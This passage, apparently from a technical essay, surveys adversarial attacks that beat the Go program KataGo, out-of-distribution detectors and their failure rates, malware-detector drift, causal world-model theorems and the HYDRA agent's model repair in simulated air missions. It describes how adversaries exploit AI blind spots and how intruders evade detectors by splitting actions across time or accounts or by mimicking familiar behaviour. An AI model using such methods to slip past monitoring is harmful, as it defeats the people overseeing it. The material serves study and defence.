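These shares come from Tseng and colleagues, who estimated that KataGo's training used more compute than Wang and colleagues had reported. This lowers the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%. The ratio for the transformer is much higher because its training was short, at 563 GPU-days, and because the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The additional training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer itself.

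The defender seems to have the advantage when each round is judged by the compute it took. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. In the fourth round, the defender needed 8 GPU-days, and the adversary then needed 1,195 to respond. Stopping a fixed adversary takes little compute because it steers every game towards similar positions, so the defender can learn the right replies from a small share of its training games.

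However, a defender can train only against attacks that somebody has already found, so it has to search for them as well. It also needs to cover every variation, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. This imbalance lasted beyond the first round because the programs learned each variation more or less separately, instead of learning from one ring how to judge all rings.

Defences made attacks require more compute for a time. The original adversary passed a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated, from the trend of their later run, that reaching the same win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. But the adversary that beat the May 2024 network 75% of the time had used less than 3,700 GPU-days, including all its earlier training. Progress in these runs is hard to predict because an adversary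 may improve little for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly find a strategy that works.

### Do the networks lack a feature that amateurs learn?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent the cyclic shape, which amateurs easily learn, even after the programs have trained on many examples in which it decides the game. A human player can treat all the variations as one problem, solved by capturing the inner group before the ring falls, so someone who can beat one version of the attack can almost certainly beat them all. The programs' uneven progress looks more like pattern recognition, since they handle rings that resemble their training examples and fail on others. The last of the nine adversaries won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 version, which it had never played, so two programs with different defensive training still shared weaknesses.

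The evidence about amateurs is weaker than that about the programs. It consists mainly of an expert's assessment of the positions, a novice's few games and the adversary's low rank on a public server. The claim is still believable because the moves that save the ring are simple captures.

It is less clear whether the networks lack any representation of the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network on boards with closed and broken rings. The early layers showed no comparable difference, but in layer 26 a few channels differed strongly across the whole board. The network therefore responds to a closed ring in some way, although the response may be only a wrong count of the ring's liberties. A missing representation of the ring can't explain the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring.

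Wu offers a more specific explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack. A convolutional network can move information only a short distance per layer. A simple way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line or a branching shape, where the total reaches an end. In a ring, the total can keep going round and include the same liberties again. As a made-up example, take a ring of 20 stones with four liberties and a total that moves one stone per layer. After 40 layers, the total has gone round twice and reached eight, so the ring appears much safer to the network than it is.

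Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity and almost never improve its results in training. He was more than 70% confident that he was broadly right to attribute the problem to the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data.

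On this account, KataGo's problem resembles that of the fighter jet whose training missions all had launchers with a range of 50 km. In both cases, two rules agree on nearly every training example, and the system learns the one that is easier to compute. KataGo would be following a general rule that is wrong for rings, so its failure doesn't prove that it relies only on resemblance to past positions.

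The vision transformer's failure is strong evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might behave differently, but theirs had 16 layers and failed even on small boards, where relating distant points is easier. The other part of the explanation could still be right, because any network may learn only an approximate count if exceptions are rare enough.

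A commenter on another online discussion, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, had also suspected convolutions and predicted that further training would only move the weakness around. New variations did keep appearing, because there were too many for nine rounds of training to cover. But the nine-round defenders still beat the old adversaries, probably because their training data included games from every earlier round.

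Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style may never explore the positions that reveal the error. The transformer's vulnerability to the original adversary fits this explanation, since it appeared early in training and didn't fade as the program became stronger. But the experiments don't isolate self-play, because every program attacked had trained that way. A fair test would need a strong Go program trained by another method, such as PSRO or the one behind DeepNash, and neither team built one. The nine-round defender faced more varied opponents, which helped but wasn't enough.

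### Does a flaw matter if it almost never comes up?

These losing positions are extremely rare unless someone looks for them. Many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. A flaw that appears in fewer than one game in a thousand hardly matters for practice games or analysis.

The comparison with humans may also be unfair. In the discussion where Wu explained his theory, one commenter imagines querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. It would be doubtful whether someone who won this way had really beaten Carlsen. Humans may have similar blind spots, but nobody can search for them by testing an unchanging copy of a human player millions of times. The Go results therefore don't prove that people would hold up better against an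 equally thorough attack.

Even a rare flaw is a problem for anyone who relies on such a program in a contest, because an opponent can keep steering games towards it. A released program doesn't change, and opponents can often get a copy to practise on. Once the method is known, they don't need a copy, as Pelrine showed by beating someone else's bot.

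## Recognising that a situation is new

While KataGo was losing its ring of stones, it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. With an earlier alarm, a human player could have stepped in to save the ring. Researchers have built many detectors meant to raise such alarms, mostly for image classifiers and computer security.

### From a score to an alarm

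A detector computes a number for each input x, the score s(x), and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold t. Most detectors reuse a classifier that learned to sort familiar inputs into classes. The classifier produces a raw output f_k(x) for each class k and converts these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x))

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual scores into those that use these outputs and those that use the network's *features*, the numbers h(x) in its last layer before the outputs. The first two scores below use outputs and the last uses features.

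- **Highest class probability:** s(x) = the largest p_k(x). It is low when no class stands out.
- **Energy:** s(x) = log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)), which is the energy with its sign reversed. It is low when all the raw outputs are low.
- **Distance from training features** (Mahalanobis distance): s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c). Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and C describes how much the features normally vary around it. A deviation of 6 counts as (6/2)² = 9 in a feature that normally varies by about 2, but only as 1 in a feature that normally varies by about 6.

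A classifier's raw outputs of 8, 3 and 3 give a highest class probability of 98.7%, and so do outputs of 3, −2 and −2, because the conversion to probabilities depends only on the gaps between outputs. Their energy scores differ, at 8.0 and 3.0, so a detector that uses energy can distinguish the two inputs.

Raising the threshold catches more new inputs but also flags more familiar ones. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*:

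AUROC = P(s(familiar) > s(new)) + ½ P(s(familiar) = s(new))

AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random new one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two new ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or *FPR95*, uses one particular threshold:

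FPR95 = P(s(familiar) < t), with t set so that P(s(new) < t) = 0.95

Many papers instead treat familiar inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold t so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of new inputs that also pass. A "false positive" is then a new input mistaken for a familiar one. Li and colleagues use this convention.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is new, and a detector flags 95% of new situations and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are new and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general,

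P(new | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of situations that are new, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AUROC doesn't depend on how common new inputs are. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still produce so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

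Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the change lasts. With the same detector, the chance that the situation really is new rises from about 2% after one alarm to 27% after two in a row and 87% after three. This calculation assumes the detector's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. For example, a software update can make harmless network traffic look odd for a whole day, causing repeated false alarms.

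### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs move away from its training examples. The network's units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output is a linear function, f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k.

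Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The path eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

The gap between the highest output and the others therefore grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the class with the higher output gets a probability of 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same v_k in that region, and the result holds for almost every direction. A network that sorts radar contacts by speed could be nearly certain about an object ten times faster than anything in its training data, because the object lies so far to one side of the boundary between classes.

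Other designs avoid this. In a radial basis function network, each output is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every output approaches zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to an ordinary network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range. These remedies also don't address new inputs that lie close to familiar ones.

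Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance score would flag dogs as new. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling the three classes apart had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented both animals in much the same way. Scores based on the network's outputs have a further problem because they measure doubt about which class to choose. That doubt can be high for a familiar photograph with several objects and low for an unfamiliar object. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, output-based scores accepted more than 60% of new images as familiar, on average, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

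Training a system on some unfamiliar examples mainly helps it recognise new inputs that resemble them. In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It could then flag bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A defender could use known attacks as training examples in the same way, but an opponent's next attack may not resemble any of them.

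### Why a model of the data can also fail

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its inputs and assigns each input a likelihood, but a low likelihood is not a reliable sign that an input is new. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the model assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to new photographs of the same kinds as its training data. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new animal and vehicle photographs 3.464, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

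Each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical picture of a house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical familiar photograph. Yet the pictures that models of this kind generate look like their training data.

Both facts can hold because likelihood here means *density*, and the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. A bell curve with d dimensions is densest at its centre, but each dimension adds about σ² to a sample's squared distance from the centre, where σ is the standard deviation. Nearly all samples therefore lie about σ√d from the centre. With 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55 standard deviations, so the point with the highest likelihood looks nothing like a typical sample. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*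 (2022) gives this as a reason why familiar inputs can get low likelihoods.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the error favours simple images. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they fill a much thinner region, and a model can give that region a high density but almost no total probability. The paper's detector therefore accepts an input only if its density is high and the region around it extends in enough directions. It matched or beat the best existing methods that used the same generative models.

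Li and colleagues object that even a perfect model of familiar data isn't enough to tell whether an input x is new. That depends on the ratio p(x | new)/p(x | familiar), and the model gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones follow a bell curve around 2. A detector that flags numbers with low likelihood under the familiar curve would flag −3, although −3 is even less likely to come from the new group than 0 is. The best detector would flag only high numbers, but designing it requires knowing something about the new group.

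### When detection can be learned at all

Fang and colleagues examine whether a detector that learns only from familiar examples can approach the best possible performance as the number of examples grows. Because nobody knows in advance what the new data will be, the detector must do this for every combination of familiar and new data in some range. They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and new inputs may overlap, and that it can be impossible even when they don't. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, learning across all the non-overlapping cases is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Learning is possible for some narrower ranges, such as when new images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

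Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that a detector can learn to recognise new inputs if each lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. Without a minimum distance, new inputs could lie in any of the gaps that a finite set of training examples leaves. With one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts a new input, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a bounded size, the designers can work out in advance how many examples they need. A limit on how abruptly the probability density can change gives similar guarantees, provided familiar and new inputs do not overlap. But an opponent can deliberately break the distance assumption by copying familiar behaviour as closely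 as the plan allows.

Recent benchmarks have also found no detector that is best overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors for image classifiers changed with the type of network and with how far the new images were from the familiar ones. They cite a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same design, in which no detector was best for every network. They also predicted a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a trained network's features, without any new data. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by 55 to 80%. But that figure is based on the best detector on each shortlist, and a user would still have to guess which one that was.

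A detection method can have a respectable AUROC and still have a high error rate. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that OpenMax, an older method used as a baseline, averaged an AUROC of 0.89 on six sets of new images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but its FPR95 averaged 34%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, its FPR95 was 48%. It is also hard to predict how much a shift will reduce a model's accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for doing this, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. They worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for all the real ones.

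### How quickly a security system goes out of date

Attackers rewrite their programs and change their methods as defenders catch up, so computer security provides a long record of unfamiliar inputs. The US Air Force asked RAND, an American research organisation, to examine the limits of AI in war. The resulting report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), studied detecting network intrusions and identifying malware (software written to do harm). It found that distribution shift in the data for both tasks significantly limited what AI could do.

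One recommended method is to divide a dataset into segments and see how performance changes over time. If the segments are in chronological order, engineers can train a system on the earliest and test it on each later one. The drop in performance from one segment to the next gives a decay rate, which engineers can use to estimate how long the system will last before it needs complete retraining.

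*AsmRAG* (2026) reports F1 scores that can illustrate the calculation. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are malware with the share of malware that the system flags. EMBER uses features of the program file, ResNeXt+ uses an image made from that file, and AsmRAG uses a language model to look up known code that does similar things.

| Test period | EMBER | ResNeXt+ | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
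| June–September 2023 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| October 2023–January 2024 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| February–May 2024 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| June–December 2024 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.951 |

EMBER's F1 fell 4.3 points in about 13 months, measured between the middles of the first and last periods, or roughly 0.3 points a month. If its owner needs an F1 of at least 0.90, EMBER would stay usable for about 15 months from the middle of the first period, assuming a steady decline. A single new attack method could push it below that threshold much sooner.

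AsmRAG lost only 1.7 points. The paper's explanation is that new variants keep the malicious logic of old ones even when their surface features change. The smaller drop fits that explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. AsmRAG also depends on finding a known program that works similarly, so the results don't show how it would handle an attack with new logic.

Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a further check for shift. For any one feature, such as the length of a connection, let F(x) be the share of records with a value of at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

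D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures D, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in old and new data. If 70% of connections used to last under a second and 40% do now, D is at least 0.30. With 1,000 records in each group, D would exceed about 0.06 by chance only 5% of the time. With a million in each, that threshold drops to about 0.002, so on a busy network the test will flag differences too small to matter. The test needs no labels, so it is easy to run every day. But it checks one feature at a time, and it can't detect a concept shift in which the traffic looks the same but a different part of it is now malicious.

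Frequent retraining is the obvious response to decay, but a lack of recent data can limit how good the system becomes. Steier and colleagues found that the recency of data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data is useful, the system has less to learn from.

### Scores that borrow from the future

Many published scores for malware detectors are too high because researchers shuffled samples from different years before dividing them into training and test sets. The training set then contains programs that appeared after the ones in the test set, including later variants of the same malware, whereas a detector in real use can't train on programs that don't exist yet. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, trace this finding to earlier work on time and bias in malware tests, and *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) calls the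 mistake "temporal snooping".

*DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a fair test. All training samples must be older than all test samples, the samples within a test must come from the same time window, and the share of malware must match the share in the real world. The last condition matters for the same reason as the base rate of new situations, because a test set that is half malware makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they will be in use. The paper summarises performance over N test periods by the *area under time*:

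AUT = [1/(N − 1)] Σₖ ½[P(k) + P(k + 1)], with k running from 1 to N − 1

where P(k) is the performance in period k. For EMBER's four scores above, the AUT is 0.928. The single number is convenient for ranking systems, but it hides the decline that an owner would want to know about.

Sorting samples by age is difficult. Windows programs carry a compilation date, but nothing forces it to be accurate. Raff and Kapoor examined 2.9 million programs and found unreliable dates about as often in harmless programs as in malware. Some malware authors forge the date to mislead investigators, while some honest developers replace it so that repeated builds produce identical files. Models built to estimate when a program first appeared had errors comparable to a large part of the dataset's collection period, and none could put the files in a useful order. Researchers therefore need outside records of when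 each file was first seen. Those records can lag, since one security company may see a file 100 days before it reaches VirusTotal, the service that most researchers rely on.

Even with good dates, the measured drift depends on the method. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found drift in every configuration it tried, but the strength of the signal depended heavily on the length of the time window, the kind of classifier and the choice of samples. Where the malware runs can matter too. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that detectors trained on malware running in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, perform much worse on people's actual computers.

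### Attacks made of ordinary steps

Many detectors score one input at a time, so an attacker can evade them by combining ordinary steps in a new way. For example, an intruder might log in with a stolen password, open a shared folder, search it, copy some files, compress them and upload the result. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each of these six actions occurs in one session in ten, independently of the others. A detector that flags only actions occurring in fewer than one session in a hundred would flag none of them, even though all six occur together in only one session in a million.

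A detector that scores whole sessions would catch this intruder, but the intruder can respond by spreading the steps over several weeks or several accounts. The defender then has to examine longer histories, which contain many more new but harmless combinations, so the base-rate problem returns and is worse. The combination of six actions would also be less rare in real traffic than the multiplication suggests, because people who copy files often compress and upload them.

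Monitoring outcomes avoids some of these difficulties because it can detect worse results than expected even when the inputs look ordinary. It can also reveal a concept shift, which no test on inputs alone can do. But it detects problems only after a delay. Suppose a system normally wins 80% of its games, and an opponent's new tactic cuts this to 40%. A loss is then three times as likely with the tactic as without it (60% against 20%), and a win is half as likely. If the system's operators start from a 1 in 1,000 chance that the opponent has such a tactic, they need about 18 games on average before the evidence raises that chance to 50%. By then the system will have lost about 11 games instead of the usual three or four. The operators would need more games if they didn't know how much the tactic would lower the win rate.

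*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found a similar delay with detectors that monitor an agent's whole run. It tested eight of them on LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but the best detector took time to detect a change in the game's physics. The SAIL-ON trials measured the same kind of delay.

In security, a defender may learn only weeks later that a program was malicious. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) treats such delayed labels as a separate problem from drift. An agent that predicts the result of each action can get evidence sooner, by comparing each prediction with what happens next.

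## Adapting by revising a model of the world

An agent that compares its predictions with events needs a model of the world to predict from. The model may be an explicit description of how the world works, or it may be implicit in a network's weights. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that does well under enough different changes to its environment must have learned, explicitly or implicitly, what causes what.

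### Why robustness requires knowledge of causes

The theorem describes the world as a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change in the world is an *intervention*. It forces a variable to a new value, or shifts the value it would have had, and leaves the rest of the network alone. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and the outcome has a utility. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

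δ = average utility of the best policy − average utility of the agent's policy

Suppose the agent has zero regret after every such intervention, including interventions that happen only with some probability. Then, for almost every network, an observer could use the agent's choices alone to work out all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate network that may lack some weak causal links, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any intervention the agent knows about.

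The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep control of an outcome in a changing world only if it knows how the outcome's direct causes affect it, what affects those causes and how, and so on back through the network of causes.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's best choice flips. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pilot can take a short route past a missile launcher or a long route around it. The short route is worth 1 if the launcher is off and −3 if it is on, and the long route is always worth 0. The launcher is on with probability r, which the observer doesn't know. The observer now tells the pilot that a saboteur will switch the launcher off with probability p. The short route is then worth, on average,

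p + (1 − p)(1 − 4r)

If a perfect pilot switches to the short route just as p passes 0.5, this value must be zero at p = 0.5, so r must be 0.5. The observer can then force a nearby radar off and repeat the test. If the pilot's switching point moves, the radar influences the launcher.

### What the theorem leaves out

The pilot in this example knows exactly what the saboteur might do, and the theorem likewise assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, so they require at least as much causal knowledge, and the agent also has to find out what changed.

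The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, which rules out most games and battles. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without that restriction. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low average regret over a set of prediction tasks instead of low regret on every task, and covers agents that see only part of the world. On this account, an agent needs to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test. It can do well without an accurate model if its tasks require predicting only one step ahead.

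None of these results provides a way to obtain the model. Records in which X and Y occur together may fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well, so ordinary training data can leave the direction of causation undetermined. The interventions also change variables that are already in the network. Richens and Everitt note that adding a new variable doesn't naturally count as an intervention, so the theorem doesn't cover a weapon of a kind the model has no variable for. I think this is the most serious gap for unprecedented tactics, because the new variable may be exactly what makes them surprising.

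An agent also does not need to represent its causal model as an explicit graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph gave no direct benefit when the agents could see everything, but it helped when they could see only part of the environment or when its layout changed.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that a planner handle unannounced changes by keeping probabilities for both the current state of the world and which change has occurred. A simpler approach is to wait until a prediction fails, then search for a change to the model that would have predicted what happened.

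### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA works this way. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built it for a pole-balancing task, Angry Birds and a Minecraft task. Its model is a list of statements in a planning language called PDDL+, which describes the agent's actions, sudden events such as a bird hitting a block, and continuous processes such as the bird's flight. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, later adapted it to military simulators. The cycle runs as follows:

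1. HYDRA combines its observations with rules that people wrote in advance, and searches for a plan that reaches the goal.
2. It uses the model to predict the states that the plan will produce.
3. It carries out the plan and records the states that actually occur.
4. It calculates how far the two sequences differ.
5. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it tries small changes to the model, such as raising or lowering one number by a fixed step. It reruns the plan in each changed model, keeps the change that brings the prediction closest to the observations, and repeats this until the difference falls below the threshold.
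6. It makes its next plan with the repaired model.

The difference, or *inconsistency*, is a discounted sum over the steps i of the plan:

C = Σᵢ γⁱ × distance(observed state i, expected state i), with γ between 0 and 1

The discount γ gives later steps less weight, because small early errors compound.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the model of Angry Birds sets gravity at 10 m/s², but the game's gravity has risen to 12. The bird is then 1 metre lower than predicted after one second, 4 metres lower after two and 9 metres lower after three. With γ = 0.9, the inconsistency is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 9 = 10.7. Lowering the model's gravity to 9 would increase the inconsistency to 16.05. Raising it to 11 would halve the inconsistency to 5.35, and raising it to 12 would reduce it to zero.

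One shot can be enough for such a repair because gravity is a separate item in the model. Mohan and colleagues argue that a change in the world usually affects only a few items, so the agent can keep the rest. A network that learned to aim by trial and error has no separate setting for gravity, so it would need many more shots to relearn its aim.

### When a missile flies further

In Chao and colleagues' simulated mission, two aircraft have to destroy a radar station and get past a surface-to-air missile launcher. The aircraft act at the same time and at irregular intervals, so the predicted steps don't line up with the observed ones. The researchers therefore dropped the sum over steps and compared only the final states, with a penalty of 10 for each aircraft lost unexpectedly.

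Now the missile's range increases. HYDRA plans a route just outside the old range, and its model predicts that both aircraft will return and the target will be destroyed. But the launcher shoots down both aircraft, and the inconsistency between prediction and outcome is 20. HYDRA tries the changes it is allowed to make to its model. Making the target tougher would explain its survival but not the loss of the aircraft. Extending the missile's range by one map grid cell does predict that loss. In the medium-fidelity simulator, this repair took 74 seconds on an ordinary computer and removed 95% of the inconsistency. HYDRA then planned a route around the larger danger zone, and in the next battle the prediction matched the outcome.

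When several repairs explain a battle equally well, HYDRA picks the one that changes the model least. If the range had grown by three cells, adding one cell to the model might be enough to explain the loss, and the next route could still be too close. HYDRA might then need to lose more aircraft before it found the full range.

Luck causes a different problem. In about half of these battles, one aircraft dodged the missiles and destroyed the target while the other was lost. The model predicted that every aircraft on the new route would survive, so the inconsistency stayed at 10 and no available repair could remove it.

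### Results of the air missions

Chao and colleagues ran campaigns of 20 battles and introduced a change at a random point in each. The baseline was the same agent without detection or repair. In the high-fidelity simulator, it never destroyed the target after a change, and it lost its aircraft every time after the missile change. The table gives HYDRA's results after each change. The medium-fidelity simulator is less random, and the paper gives no baseline figures for it.

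| Change | Target destroyed, high fidelity | Aircraft survived, high fidelity | Target destroyed, medium fidelity | Aircraft survived, medium fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 9% | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| Tougher target | 64% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe weather | 71% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Protected site near the target | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Enemy aircraft patrol elsewhere | not tested | not tested | 100% | 50% |
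| Advanced enemy aircraft appear | not tested | not tested | 100% | 50% |

The low figures for the protected site are a success because the right response there is to abort the mission. After the change, the baseline hit the site in every battle, while HYDRA hit it in 5% of them.

The missile result, a rise in survival from 0% to 64%, is less impressive than it looks because HYDRA mostly learned to keep its aircraft out of danger and seldom completed the mission. That fits the scoring, which Chao and colleagues weighted towards aircraft survival.

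The percentages also seem to come from a single campaign for each change. The 9% and 64% after the missile change match one and seven battles out of eleven, and HYDRA's 78% success rate before the change matches seven of the other nine. If so, HYDRA's true rate of destroying the target after the change could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The difference between the simulators is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are uncertain.

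Model repair made HYDRA less successful when nothing had changed. Before the missile change, HYDRA destroyed the target in 78% of battles, compared with 100% for the baseline. Before the target became tougher, the figures were 83% and 100%. The shortfalls of 22 and 17 points equal HYDRA's false-alarm rates in the same tests, so the failed missions and the false alarms probably occurred in the same battles. Chao and colleagues say their model didn't yet account for all the ordinary randomness of the high-fidelity simulator.

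All these repairs happen after a battle ends. HYDRA usually loses the first battle after a change, and it needed three repairs to handle severe weather because a storm could be anywhere along the route. The researchers had to add a memory of earlier guesses so that HYDRA wouldn't return to places it had already considered. Repair during a mission is still future work.

### Useful repairs for the wrong reason

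HYDRA can make only five kinds of change to its model, which its designers chose in advance because trying every variable would take too long. It can change areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, whether a protected site is close to a target, the range of each enemy's missiles, and how much damage each enemy can take. HYDRA's original model didn't account for the longer missile range, but its designers had already made missile range adjustable.

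HYDRA can adapt even when the true cause of a change isn't on its list of possible explanations. When advanced enemy jets appeared and shot down its aircraft, HYDRA often inferred that the ground launcher's range had grown. It planned a wider route around the launcher, which happened to avoid the jets as well. The same mistake helped when enemy aircraft moved their patrols. In both cases, HYDRA destroyed the target every time in the medium-fidelity simulator.

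This worked because the old route already ran close to the launcher, so a wider detour also led away from the jets. If the jets had waited on the far side of the detour, the aircraft would have flown towards them because of the false explanation. An opponent who knew which explanations were available to HYDRA might place jets there deliberately.

Mohan and colleagues justify the SAIL-ON assumption of a single, lasting change by analogy with machine faults. If components fail independently, two simultaneous failures are much rarer than one. The analogy is weak for a contest because an opponent can deliberately combine a new weapon with a new route.

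### Models that can gain new parts

Other SAIL-ON teams gave their agents more freedom to revise their models. Coltrane, a system that Holder and colleagues summarise, writes its model as a probabilistic program and searches for the smallest change to the program that explains its observations. Because the model is probabilistic, it can in principle represent the kind of chance events that HYDRA's repairs couldn't handle. Coltrane also searches for better ways to evaluate its plans in the changed world, since a correct model doesn't help an agent that still evaluates positions as it did before the change. Its developers tested it on Monopoly and on ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom.

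*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that experiments. It combines a planner with neural networks that detect unfamiliar images and unlikely behaviour by others. Its task is to make a pogo stick in a world like Minecraft. If the crafting table has vanished, no plan can succeed, so the agent sets itself smaller goals, such as opening a safe, visiting other rooms or approaching a trader, and plans again when it finds something useful.

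If an action produces only some of its expected effects, the agent records the new effects and replans. If it produces none of them, the agent looks for a missing precondition, tries other actions it knows, and can use reinforcement learning to learn a new way to carry out the step. This agent can add facts and skills, while HYDRA's repairs in the air missions only changed settings already in its model.

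According to Goel and colleagues, the way the agent represents the world puts a hard limit on which novelties it can capture. The agent also struggles to adapt to something that only its vision network has flagged, because the network detects that an image is unusual but doesn't identify what is unusual about it. In tests, the agents completed their tasks efficiently despite a variety of changes that an outside team had concealed from them.

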